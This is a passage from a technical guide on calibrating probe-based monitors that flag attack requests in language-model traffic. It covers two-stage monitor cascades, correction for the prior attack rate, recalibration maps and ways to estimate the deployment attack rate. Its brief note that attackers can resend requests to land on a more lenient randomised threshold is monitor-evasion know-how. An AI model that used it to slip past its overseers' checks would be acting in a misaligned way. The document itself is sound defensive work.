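If the losses are 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a miss and 0.1 for a check, the second monitor should receive every message with a true probability between 0.01 and 0.9. For a balanced probe at a 1% deployment rate, these limits are scores of 0.5 and 0.999. A score of 0.5 is therefore at the bottom of the uncertain range, not in the middle. In the example with normally distributed scores, the second monitor would receive about 13% of the traffic and 84% of the positives.

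Kramár and colleagues use this design to combine their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. To find the thresholds, they start by sending every message to the language model. They then reassign messages to the probe from both ends of the ranking, clearing those with the lowest scores and flagging those with the highest. At each step they choose the end that adds the least weighted error per language model call avoided. This can reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

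For some budgets, the best policy switches at random between two pairs of thresholds. The team notes that this is risky against attackers, who can resend a request until they get the more lenient pair. The policy with the lowest error always uses a single fixed pair.

The combination had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty in both results is large. The team seems to have picked the best point using test data, which would make the result look slightly better than it is. The team reports the share of messages sent to the language model as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The share could differ in real traffic, since more than a third of the prompts in the team's listed test sets are attacks.

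McKenzie and colleagues choose cases by rank instead. Their two-stage monitor sends a language model the k% of cases ranked closest to the median score, then averages the two stages' scores for those cases. They also tried sending the cases with the highest or lowest scores, but the median rule worked most consistently. With that rule, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that checked 40% of the cases gave about the same AUROC as one that checked all of them.

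The median rule suits balanced data. If half the cases are positive and the probe ranks them well, the positives are mostly in the upper half and the negatives in the lower half, so the median falls where the classes overlap. This holds even if the scores are all too high or too low. In the example with normal scores, the median of balanced data is exactly 0.5, and the 10% of cases closest to it, whose classification is least certain, have scores between about 0.36 and 0.64.

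When positives are rare, the median score of the traffic is close to the median score of the negatives. In the example, the median falls to 0.064 at a deployment rate of 1%, and a message with that score has a 0.07% chance of being positive. The rule would mostly send the language model ordinary messages that the probe had ranked well below the likely positives. The table compares the rule with sending the highest-scoring messages, for a million messages that contain 10,000 positives.

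| Messages sent to the second monitor | Number sent | Positives among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% closest to the median | 100,000 | about 70 |
| 10% with the highest scores | 100,000 | about 8,400 |

Messages above the range keep their probe scores, so the system can still flag the positives among them. But most of the messages that would raise alarms never reach the language model, so it can't remove the false alarms. In this example, the median rule would have to send 97% of the traffic to the language model to include half of the positives.

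McKenzie's team tested the rules only on evaluation sets that were half positive, so the median rule's advantage over sending the highest-scoring messages may not carry over to real traffic. Its AUROC may not either. AUROC does not depend on class frequencies when each message's score is fixed, but under the median rule, a message's final score depends on which other messages arrive with it.

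## Correcting the probabilities when the deployment rate is known

A developer who only needs alarms can adjust the threshold without correcting the probe's scores. Correct probabilities are necessary for other uses, such as varying the threshold with the possible harm from each message or estimating how many attacks arrived last week by adding up the probabilities.

To correct the probabilities, the developer needs to first recalibrate the probe on held-out data, then add the prior offset, and finally check the result on any labelled deployment data.

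### The correction formula

The prior offset applies to logits, but some software outputs only probabilities. Elkan proved an equivalent formula for a probability p that is correct at the training rate:

p_d = p · r / [p · r + (1 − p) · s]

where r = π_d / π_t and s = (1 − π_d) / (1 − π_t). If a probe calibrated on balanced data gives a message a score of 0.97 and 0.5% of messages in deployment are positive, r is 0.01, s is 1.99 and the corrected probability is 0.14. Elkan considers balanced training data a reasonable choice when the deployment rate is still unknown, because the developer can apply the formula later.

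Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the version for any number of classes. Each class's probability is multiplied by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, and the results are rescaled to add up to one:

p_d(i) = [π_d(i) / π_t(i)] · p(i) / Σ_j [π_d(j) / π_t(j)] · p(j)

This is the same as adding log(π_d(i) / π_t(i)) to the logit of each class i. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of harmless, cyberattack and bioweapon requests gives a message probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the three classes make up 98%, 1.5% and 0.5% of deployment traffic, the corrected probabilities are 0.956, 0.037 and 0.007.

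Saerens and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data with 20 features. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases from each of two classes and tested it on sets with different class frequencies. When 10% of the test cases belonged to the first class, correcting the network's probabilities with the true frequencies raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. Without the correction, the network was barely more accurate than always choosing the more common class, which would have scored 90%. For many monitors, class frequencies change much more than this between training and deployment.

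If a developer balanced the data by discarding negatives at random and kept each one with probability β, the formula becomes

p_d = β · p / (β · p + 1 − p)

*Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues, 2015) analyses this case. Correcting with β only restores the class frequencies of the original collection. If 5% of that collection was positive but only 0.1% of deployment traffic is, the developer still needs to apply the offset from 5% to 0.1%.

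With two classes, the correction is the same change to the probe's constant b that King and Zeng recommend, so the ranking and AUROC stay the same. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues point out that discarding negatives biases the probabilities but does not change their order.

With three or more classes, the correction can change how messages rank by their probability of belonging to a given class. Suppose the three-class probe gives two messages the same 50% chance of being a cyberattack request. It assigns the remaining 50% to harmless requests for the first message and to bioweapon requests for the second. After correction, the first message has a 1.5% chance of being a cyberattack request and the second has a 75% chance, because harmless requests are far more common than bioweapon requests.

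### Recalibration maps

The correction formula, like the prior offset, requires a probe that is calibrated at the training rate, as *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) also notes. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2020), Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar therefore recalibrate on held-out data before adjusting for the new class frequencies.

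The common recalibration maps differ in how many errors they can fix. In the table, z is the probe's logit, or z_i for class i when there are several classes.

| Map | Output | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | logit z / T | The slope |
| Platt scaling | logit a + s·z | The slope and the constant |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | logits z_i / T + b_i | One slope for all classes and a constant for each |
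| Isotonic regression | probability from a rising step function of z | Any distortion that preserves the ranking |

Temperature scaling leaves a logit of zero at zero for any T, so it cannot correct a probe whose scores are all too high. Alexandari and colleagues found this weakness in image classifiers on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10. After temperature scaling, the average predictions differed from the true class frequencies even when the test data had the same class frequencies as the calibration data. The difference was much smaller for calibration methods that add a constant for each class. Bias-corrected temperature scaling, which adds these constants, is the same as Platt scaling when there are two classes.

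Platt scaling is a logistic regression with the probe's score as its only input, the same model used to estimate the calibration slope. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* describes it as a popular way to correct the severely biased predictions that come from discarding negatives. For a probe, the input should be the logit rather than the probability, because the prior correction adds a constant to the logit. The corrected logit is not a linear function of the probability, so a regression on probabilities could not reproduce the correction exactly.

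Isotonic regression is more flexible but needs more data, especially at high scores. If the highest-scoring group in a balanced calibration set contains 50 positives and no negatives, isotonic regression gives that group a probability of 1. The logit of 1 is infinite, so the prior offset leaves the probability at 1. With one negative in the group, the corrected probability at a deployment rate of 1% would be 0.34, and with two it would be 0.20.

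Platt scaling avoids these jumps by assuming that the calibration curve is a straight line in logits. This assumption is hard to check at the scores that matter most. In the example with normal scores, a message needs a balanced logit of 6.9 to have a 50% chance of being positive at a deployment rate of 0.1%. A calibration set of 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives would contain about 36 positives above that score and almost certainly no negatives, so the fitted line at that point depends on cases with much lower scores.

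After recalibration, π_t in the formula must be the share of positives in the recalibration data. Suppose a developer trains a probe on balanced data and then fits Platt scaling on held-out data with 20% positives. For a deployment rate of 1%, the correct offset is −3.21. Using −4.60, the offset for balanced data, would make the odds a quarter of their correct value. If the recalibration data have the same class frequencies as deployment, no offset is needed.

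### An example with logits twice too large

The probe in an earlier example had logits twice as large as they should be. If 0.1% of messages in deployment are positive, the prior offset is −6.91. Platt scaling on balanced held-out data would give a slope of 0.5 and a constant of zero, so the developer should halve each logit and then add the offset. The table compares this correction with two incorrect ones.

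| Probe's logit | Halve, then add offset (correct) | Add offset only | Add offset, then halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.994 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

Adding the offset before halving is wrong because the offset then gets halved too, which is the same as assuming that about 3% of messages are positive instead of 0.1%.

### Checking on deployment data

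Checking the corrected probabilities on a random sample of traffic is inefficient when positives are rare. A sample of 1,000 messages at a deployment rate of 1% would contain about 10 positives, with a standard deviation of about 3. The developer can do better by labeling messages with higher corrected probabilities. Choosing messages by score does not bias this check, because a calibrated probability should match the fraction of positives at each score.

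Suppose the developer labels 500 messages whose corrected probabilities average 0.2. If the probabilities are right, about 100 should be positive, with a standard deviation of at most 9. Finding only 50 would be strong evidence of an error. The observed odds would be 1:9 and the predicted odds 1:4, which is 2.25 times too high, so the developer could subtract roughly 0.8 from the constant.

With few labelled positives, it is safer to adjust only the constant and keep the slope from the larger held-out set. If the gaps differ between low and high scores, a new constant cannot fix them all, and the developer needs enough labels to refit the slope too.

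### An error in the assumed rate

The formula multiplies the odds by π_d / (1 − π_d), so an error in the assumed deployment rate carries over to the odds. When positives are rare, an assumed rate that is k times too high makes the odds about k times too high. The effect on the probability depends on where it started:

| Correct probability | Assumed rate 2 times too high | 10 times too high | 10 times too low |
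|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.47 |

The figures use an odds error of exactly k, which is very nearly correct at rates of 1% or less. The errors in probability are largest in the middle of the range, where many decisions fall. If the developer sets a threshold from the costs of errors, assuming a rate ten times too high has the same effect as overstating the cost of a miss tenfold.

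Even a poor estimate of the deployment rate is usually much better than none. Using a balanced probe without correction amounts to assuming a deployment rate of 50%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the probe's odds are 999 times too high. Correcting with an estimate of 1% would reduce the error to a factor of about 10.

### Correcting in the loss

A developer can also correct for class frequencies during training. One way is to weight the examples so that the training rate equals the deployment rate, which makes the offset zero. Another is logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues proposed in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment* (2021). Developers can apply it after training, like the prior offset, or in the loss, by adding the log of each class's training frequency to its logit during training and leaving that term out at deployment.

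For a probe with two classes and a chosen deployment rate, this form fits w and b in

p = σ(w·x + b + logit(π_t) − logit(π_d))

and then uses only w·x + b. If the fit puts no penalty on b, this gives exactly the same probe as ordinary training followed by the prior offset. The added term is a constant, so b simply shifts to compensate for it. Class weights, by contrast, can change the direction w as well.

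Deep networks can behave differently. *Prior2Posterior* (Bhat, More and colleagues, 2024) compared the two forms on a version of the image dataset CIFAR-100 whose most common class had 100 times as many examples as its rarest. Adjusting the trained network by its class frequencies raised accuracy on balanced test data from 47.6% to 52.9%. Retraining only its last layer with the adjusted loss raised it to 56.4%. If that layer has its own constants, the extra gain probably comes from the retraining itself, since the constants could offset the adjustment.

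Correcting the probabilities after training is more convenient for a monitor than correcting the loss, because you only need to update one number when the deployment rate changes. Correcting the loss requires retraining and relies entirely on the training examples. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that the adjusted loss assumes examples within each class have the same distribution in training and testing. It also notes that the few examples of a rare class may not generalise well. Held-out recalibration data can reveal overfitting that does not show up on the training examples.

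Menon and colleagues also tried multiplying the adjustment by coefficients other than one. According to Zhu and colleagues, they explained that this could compensate for imperfect calibration. For the probe with doubled logits, a coefficient of 2 would put the 50% point in the right place, but the other probabilities would still be too extreme. A message with a logit of 12 would get 0.14 instead of the correct 0.29. A developer who needs probabilities should correct the slope instead.

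### Synthetic positives

The formula can fail when some of the training positives are artificial. SMOTE, a common method for balancing tabular data, creates new positives at random points on the line between a real positive and one of its nearest positive neighbours. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested the correction on models trained with SMOTE.

The study used five public datasets with 768 to 8,000 cases, of which between 1.4% and 35% were positive. Liu trained two types of model that combine many decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting, and repeated five-fold cross-validation with ten random seeds. The comparison between the correction formula and isotonic regression covered only gradient boosting:

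| Gradient boosting trained with SMOTE | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.090 | 0.863 |
| Correction formula | 0.096 | 0.863 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.026 | 0.835 |

The formula did not significantly change the average calibration error (p = 0.80), and on one dataset, adult, it raised the error from 0.035 to 0.082. Isotonic regression reduced the average error by 71% but lowered AUROC, partly because Liu set aside 30% of the training data to fit it.

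The comparison gives isotonic regression an advantage. Gradient boosting had a calibration error of 0.082 even without SMOTE, so most of the error was unrelated to class frequencies and the formula could not have removed it. Isotonic regression can correct both kinds of error, and its calibration data apparently had the natural class frequencies. Liu did not report results for the recommended procedure, which is to recalibrate on balanced data and then apply the formula.

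Liu hypothesizes that the formula fails because SMOTE changes the distribution of the positives as well as their number. The calibration errors suggest a more specific reason, that SMOTE barely changed the class frequencies the models learned. A model's average prediction can't differ from the true share of positives by more than the model's expected calibration error. On adult, where 24% of cases are positive, the SMOTE model's average prediction was within about 3.5 percentage points of the true share. The formula corrects for a learned rate of 50%, so it lowered predictions that were already about right on average.

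A tree model could learn to treat the synthetic positives separately if they are easy to recognise. Liu coded categories as zeros and ones, so interpolating between two people with different jobs would give fractional values that no real person has.

Discarding negatives had a much larger effect on calibration. On a dataset with 1.4% positives, it raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395, averaged over both types of model. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set of about 50 cases, because a model trained on a balanced random sample of the same size had almost the same error. But that sample was balanced too, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the small training set from that of the changed class frequencies. A model that learned nothing from balanced data and always predicted 0.5 would have an error of 0.486 on this dataset, so the change in class frequencies could explain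 the result by itself.

In *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026) found a similar pattern with TabPFN-2.5, a network that classifies new cases from labelled examples in its input, without further training. They gave it examples with 5% to 30% positives from 11 datasets and tested it on balanced data. Without correction, its average accuracy across the two classes was 71.0%. Moving the threshold to the share of positives in the examples raised this to 79.3%, and discarding negatives raised it to 77.9%. Adding synthetic positives until the classes were equal lowered it to 69.1%. This suggests that the synthetic positives did not make the network behave as though the classes were equally common, which should have brought a gain like that from discarding negatives.

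### Effective priors

Bhat and colleagues argue that a trained network's effective prior, the class frequencies implied by its predictions, can differ from the frequencies in its training data. They estimate it by averaging the network's predicted probabilities over the training data, and use that average in place of π_t in the correction formula. They did not measure calibration, but on a version of CIFAR-100 with a 200-to-1 imbalance, correcting with the training frequencies raised accuracy from 43.4% to 48.7%, and correcting with the effective prior raised it to 49.6%.

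For an ordinary logistic probe with no penalty on b, the average prediction over the training data equals the training rate, so substituting one for the other changes nothing. The substitution can matter if the software penalises b or if the developer averages over held-out data. Alexandari and colleagues had already used the average of the recalibrated predictions on held-out data as the training rate. When they used the actual label frequencies instead, their method for estimating new class frequencies did poorly with recalibration maps that had no constants, and sometimes made the predictions worse.

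Using the effective prior only partly corrects a wrong constant. Bhat and colleagues call a correction optimal if the average corrected probability of each class matches its share of the test data, but even a probe that gives every message the same probability could meet this condition. In the example with normal scores, if b is too high by 1, the average prediction on balanced data rises only from 0.50 to about 0.59, because most scores are already close to 0 or 1. Using 0.59 as the training rate subtracts about 0.36 from the logit, which leaves almost two-thirds of the error. Platt scaling on the same data would correct the whole error.

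Neither Liu nor Bhat and colleagues tested probes on a language model's activations, so we can only infer what their results mean for probes trained on generated positives. A developer might combine real harmless messages with attack requests written by a language model. If the generated requests share a recognisable style, the probe may learn to detect that style and give real attacks lower scores than generated ones. In that case, even if half the training data is positive, the prior offset from one half won't correct the probabilities properly for real attacks.

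Suppose the probe in the example with normal scores is calibrated on generated positives, whose average logit is 2.71, but real attacks average only 0.71 with the same spread. The correct logit on balanced real data is then 0.63z + 0.63, where z is the probe's logit. At a deployment rate of 1%, the offset alone would give a message with a logit of 6 an 80% chance of being an attack, but the actual chance is 46%. Testing on held-out generated positives would not reveal the problem, because the probe is calibrated on generated positives. Platt scaling on real attacks and real harmless messages would find the correct slope and constant, so if there are too few real positives to train on, the developer should save them for recalibration.

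## Estimating the deployment rate

Both the prior offset and the cost-based threshold depend on the deployment rate, which developers seldom know. A monitor scores every message, so a developer can estimate the rate from the many unlabelled scores. This takes almost no extra work, but it assumes that the probe's false positive and false negative rates are the same in deployment as in testing. Labelling a sample of the traffic avoids that assumption but requires many labels when positives are rare.

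### From the share of flagged messages

The share of traffic that a probe flags, f, combines true and false alarms:

f = π_d · TPR + (1 − π_d) · FPR

Solving for the deployment rate gives

π_d = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) review its properties in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

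Suppose a probe catches 80% of positives and wrongly flags 2% of negatives. If it flags 2.78% of the traffic, the estimated deployment rate is (0.0278 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 1%. Using the flagged share as the rate would give an answer almost three times as high. The probe does not have to be calibrated, because the estimate uses only the two error rates at the chosen threshold, which the developer can measure on a balanced test set.

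The formula fails if the probe flags positives and negatives equally often, because the denominator is then zero. It also gives a negative rate whenever the probe flags a smaller share of the traffic than its assumed false-positive rate. Edwards and colleagues point out that no true rate could produce this result with the assumed error rates, so at least one of those error rates must be wrong for that population. In a small sample, chance can also produce a negative estimate.

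They illustrate the method with a rapid HIV test given to 225 pregnant women in East Africa, of whom 12 (5.3%) tested positive. A separate validation study had found that the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave a false positive for 3.1% of people without HIV. The corrected estimate of prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no infections. About 80% of the variance comes from the false positive rate, which the validation study estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

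### Confusion matrices

With more than two classes, a probe can confuse each class with every other. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, handle this with a method they call black-box shift estimation. It starts from a confusion matrix C, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of labelled held-out cases that belong to class j and that the classifier assigns to class i. For the probe in the example, on balanced held-out data, the matrix is:

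| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Not flagged | 0.10 | 0.49 |

Let w₁ and w₀ be the factors by which the shares of positives and negatives change between the held-out data and deployment. Under label shift, multiplying the columns by these factors must reproduce the flagged and unflagged shares of the traffic:

0.40 · w₁ + 0.01 · w₀ = 0.0278

0.10 · w₁ + 0.49 · w₀ = 0.9722

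The solution is w₁ = 0.02 and w₀ = 1.98. Half of the held-out data were positive, so the deployment rate is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%, as before. With two classes, the method is equivalent to the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Lipton and colleagues say they learned only after submitting the paper that epidemiologists had used such an estimator since 1966.

The matrix matters more with three classes. Suppose harmless, cyberattack and bioweapon requests make up 98%, 1.5% and 0.5% of traffic, and a probe labels 2% of harmless requests as cyberattacks and 1% as bioweapon requests. It labels 80% of cyberattack requests correctly and 5% as bioweapon requests, and it labels 70% of bioweapon requests correctly and 20% as cyberattacks. The probe would then label 3.3% of all traffic as cyberattacks and 1.4% as bioweapon requests, each more than twice the true share. Solving three equations instead of two recovers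 the true shares.

The method requires label shift, training examples of every class that occurs in deployment, and an invertible confusion matrix. If the matrix is close to having no inverse, small errors in its measured entries cause large errors in w. Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound that holds only when the labelled set is large enough, and the required size depends on the matrix. For the example probe, the bound requires more than 4,000 labelled cases, although the method may work with fewer.

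Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, remove the minimum sample size. They estimate the change θ = w − 1, which is zero for every class if the class frequencies have not changed, by minimising

‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ · ‖θ‖

Here b is the difference between the predicted class shares in deployment and in the held-out data. The second term is a penalty that pulls the estimated change towards zero, and Δ reflects the uncertainty in the confusion matrix. The method then uses the weights 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 and 1, so that a developer with little deployment data can apply only part of the correction. In tests on image classifiers with few deployment examples, partial weights raised accuracy by at least 10% compared with either full weights or no weights.

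For a probe trained on balanced data, however, the penalty pulls the estimated deployment rate towards 50%, because that is the rate if the class frequencies haven't changed. If the full estimate is 1%, setting λ to one half gives 25.5%, which is much further from the truth than most guesses a developer could make. To stabilise a noisy estimate, a developer should instead pull it towards a plausible low rate, such as last month's.

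### Expectation-maximisation

A flag records only whether a message scored above the threshold, so an estimate based on flags ignores the difference between a score of 0.6 and one of 0.999. The method that Saerens and colleagues introduced along with their correction formula uses the scores themselves. It is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for fitting a model when some of the data, here the labels, are missing. The developer starts with a guess for the deployment rate, usually the training rate, and repeats two steps:

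1. Correct every message's probability with the formula for a known deployment rate, using the current guess.
2. Average the corrected probabilities over the traffic and take the average as the new guess.

In the same example, if the flag is the probe's only output, the probability of being positive on balanced data is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.02), or 0.976, for a flagged message and 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.98), or 0.169, for an unflagged one. The probe flags 2.78% of the traffic, so the first average is 0.0278 × 0.976 + 0.9722 × 0.169, or 19%.

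| Round | Probability if flagged | Probability if not flagged | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.976 | 0.169 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.905 | 0.046 | 7.0% |
| 3 | 0.751 | 0.015 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 0.596 | 0.007 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.329 | 0.002 | 1.2% |
| Limit | 0.288 | 0.002 | 1.0% |

The first estimate is too high because most messages are unflagged and each contributes 0.169 to the average. Once the assumed rate falls to 19%, the same messages contribute 0.046 each, which lowers the next estimate. The process stops when the average corrected probability equals the assumed rate. After 20 rounds, the estimate is 1.01%.

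The result is the rate that makes the observed scores most probable. Alexandari and colleagues proved that this likelihood is concave, so it has no lower local peaks where the procedure could get stuck. The starting guess therefore affects only the number of rounds needed, provided it is not exactly 0% or 100%.

With only a flag to work from, EM gives the same answer as the Rogan-Gladen formula. It does better with the full range of scores. In the example with normal scores, at a deployment rate of 1%, the sampling error from 100,000 unlabelled messages would be:

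| Information used | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Flags at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Flags at the best threshold, about 0.97 | 0.075 |
| All scores, with EM | 0.063 |

Most of the improvement comes from moving the threshold. These figures assume that the developer knows the probe's error rates exactly and, for EM, that the probe is perfectly calibrated.

### Why the scores must be calibrated first

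EM assumes the probe's probabilities are correct at the training rate, so errors in them carry over to the estimate. The next table shows the rates EM converges to in the flag example when the probe's two output values are wrong and the true deployment rate is 1%.

| Error in the probe's logits | EM estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| Twice too large | 2.8% |
| Constant too high by 1 | 5.3% |
| Constant too high by 1, with the average prediction used as π_t | 2.8% |

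When the logits are twice as large as they should be, EM counts nearly every flagged message as a positive, so its estimate is roughly the share of messages flagged. An error in the constant is worse here because it also raises the probability of every unflagged message. The Rogan-Gladen estimate would stay at 1% in both cases if the same messages were flagged, because it uses measured error rates instead of the probe's probabilities.

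This is why Alexandari and colleagues recommend recalibrating with a separate constant for each class before running EM. Platt scaling does this recalibration for a two-class probe.

They also prove that, when the class frequencies have not changed, EM returns the training rate only if the developer defines that rate as the probe's average prediction. Otherwise EM estimates a change that did not happen. In their tests on retinal photographs, after temperature scaling, using the actual label frequencies as the training rate lowered accuracy by about 65 percentage points at one class mix and 92 at another. Using the average predictions raised it slightly.

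Their experiments changed opinions about which estimator to use. Without recalibration, EM had done worse than black-box shift estimation, which helps explain why researchers had turned to confusion-matrix methods. The table gives the median squared error in the estimated weights w for classifiers on CIFAR-10, with 8,000 labelled and 8,000 unlabelled images and large changes in the class frequencies. For the two confusion-matrix methods, the results are for the versions that use predicted probabilities instead of hard class assignments.

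| Recalibration | EM | Black-box shift estimation | Regularised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0080 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0069 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Temperature scaling with a constant for each class | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |

On CIFAR-100, the regularised version of black-box shift estimation was slightly better than EM when the class frequencies changed little and there was plenty of data. In the CIFAR-10 test closest to rare positives, one class fell from 10% to 1% of the images, and EM's error after recalibration was 0.00036, compared with 0.00042 for black-box shift estimation. When a class rose to 90%, EM's error was about a fifth of that of black-box shift estimation. These 2020 results are for ten-class image classifiers, and a fall from 10% to 1% is a much smaller change than a fall from 50% to 0.1%.

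Garg, Wu and colleagues prove in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) that EM's estimate approaches the true class frequencies as traffic grows, if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix, calculated from the predicted probabilities, can be inverted. For classifiers that are not perfectly calibrated, they bound the error by the sum of two terms. One falls with the square root of the number of unlabelled cases, and the other is proportional to the calibration error. More traffic reduces only the first term, so a miscalibrated probe can give a precise but wrong estimate even from ten million messages.

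In a two-class example trained on balanced data, the error from miscalibration is also proportional to the size of the change in class frequencies. A drop in positives from 50% to 1% is 98% of the largest possible change, so miscalibration has almost its full effect on a probe for rare positives.

Garg and colleagues also tested whether EM's advantage came from maximising the likelihood. When they gave the likelihood method only hard class assignments, as in a confusion matrix, its error was about the same as that of black-box shift estimation. The advantage therefore comes from the detail in the scores, which made the squared error 2 to 10 times lower, depending on how much the class frequencies changed. In one simulation with two classes, one of them at 1%, the likelihood method did best at every sample size. But the simulated classifier used the true probabilities, so this test leaves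 out the calibration error a real probe would have.

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tried EM on Jev, a commercial language-model product that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Jev has no training rate for a new task, so they substituted its average prediction on a development set, which requires no labels. They then resampled labelled test sets to simulate 50 class mixes for each of five datasets.

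EM lowered Jev's expected calibration error on the two datasets where Jev was initially worst calibrated, by 2.7 percentage points on a financial-sentiment dataset and 1.8 points on a hate-speech dataset. The changes on the other three datasets were not statistically significant.

The improvement was small compared with the error that remained. In a larger set of simulated mixes for the hate-speech data, EM alone reduced the calibration error from 0.271 to 0.254. Recalibrating on labelled development data before running EM reduced it to 0.071. Most of Jev's error was present before the class frequencies changed, and EM alone is not designed to remove it. When Iqbal and colleagues started EM from the true class frequencies of the data instead of the average predictions, the error on these two datasets rose above its uncorrected value. This agrees with the earlier result on retinal photographs.

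The simulated mixes were centred on each dataset's training frequencies, and Jev is not a probe. The study is therefore better evidence that recalibrating first helps than of how well EM would estimate a 1% deployment rate.

### Why rare positives are the hard case

When positives are rare, most flagged messages are false alarms, and the estimate depends on subtracting them accurately. In the flag example, false alarms make up 1.98 of the 2.78 percentage points. If the false-positive rate in deployment is 3% instead of the 2% measured in testing, the probe flags 3.77% of the traffic. The Rogan-Gladen formula then returns 2.3%, although the true rate is still 1%. The table compares this case with a deployment rate of 30%, using a false-positive rate of 2% in the formula for both.

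| False-positive rate in use | Estimate when the truth is 1% | Estimate when the truth is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.3% | 29.1% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 30.0% |
| 3% | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 32.7% |

An error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate shifts the estimate by about one percentage point in both columns. This is negligible at 30%, but at 1% it more than doubles the estimate, to 2.3%. Errors in recall matter much less. If the probe caught 70% of positives instead of 80%, the 1% estimate would fall to 0.87%. With flags alone, EM would not correct the false-positive error and would also return 2.3%.

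Even if the false-positive rate is the same in use as in testing, the developer has to measure it. Edwards and colleagues give Rogan and Gladen's formula for the standard error (SE), which includes this uncertainty. With n unlabelled messages and a test set of m₁ positives and m₀ negatives, it is

SE² = [ f(1 − f)/n + π_d² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − π_d)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

At low deployment rates, the factor π_d² makes the recall term tiny, while the false-positive rate term keeps nearly its full size. The next table applies the formula at a deployment rate of 1%, with 100,000 unlabelled messages and a test set containing 1,000 positives.

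| Negatives in the test set | Standard error, in percentage points | 95% interval around an estimate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | −2.5% to 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | −0.1% to 2.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.6% to 1.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

With 1,000 negatives in the test set, an estimated deployment rate of 1% is indistinguishable from zero, and adding unlabelled messages would hardly help. Distinguishing 1% from zero requires at least about 1,200 negatives. At a deployment rate of 0.1%, the requirement rises to about 124,000, even with unlimited unlabelled messages. The standard error has to be ten times smaller, which takes about a hundred times as many negatives.

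These intervals are approximate. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly because it assumes a normal distribution. Three common alternatives treat the error rates as known. With 1,000 negatives in the test set, that would ignore nearly all the uncertainty in this example. Edwards and colleagues suggest a bootstrap that resamples both the main data and the validation data.

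A stricter threshold makes the estimate more robust. Suppose the same probe, with a higher threshold, catches 40% of positives and flags 0.1% of negatives. The estimate then requires about a fifth as many test negatives for the same precision. If the probe's false-positive rate were 50% higher in deployment than in testing, the estimate would be 1.1%, compared with 2.3% at the original threshold. The threshold used to estimate the deployment rate can differ from the one used to raise alarms.

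If a developer sets a negative estimate to zero and uses it in the correction formula, the prior offset becomes minus infinity and every message gets a probability of zero, however high its score. The upper end of the interval, or a low rate based on other evidence, is a safer input.

### Auditing a sample

The direct alternative is to label a random sample of the traffic and count the positives. This estimate does not depend on the probe at all, so neither miscalibration nor a changed false-positive rate can bias it. Its standard error is √(π_d(1 − π_d)/n), where n is the number of labels. For the standard error to be a fraction r of the deployment rate, the developer needs

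n = (1 − π_d) / (π_d · r²)

When the rate is 1%, estimating it with a relative standard error of 20% takes 2,475 labels, about 25 of them positive, and gives a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 1.4%. At a rate of 0.1%, the same relative precision takes 24,975 labels. A smaller audit can still set an upper limit. If 300 random messages contain no positives, the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

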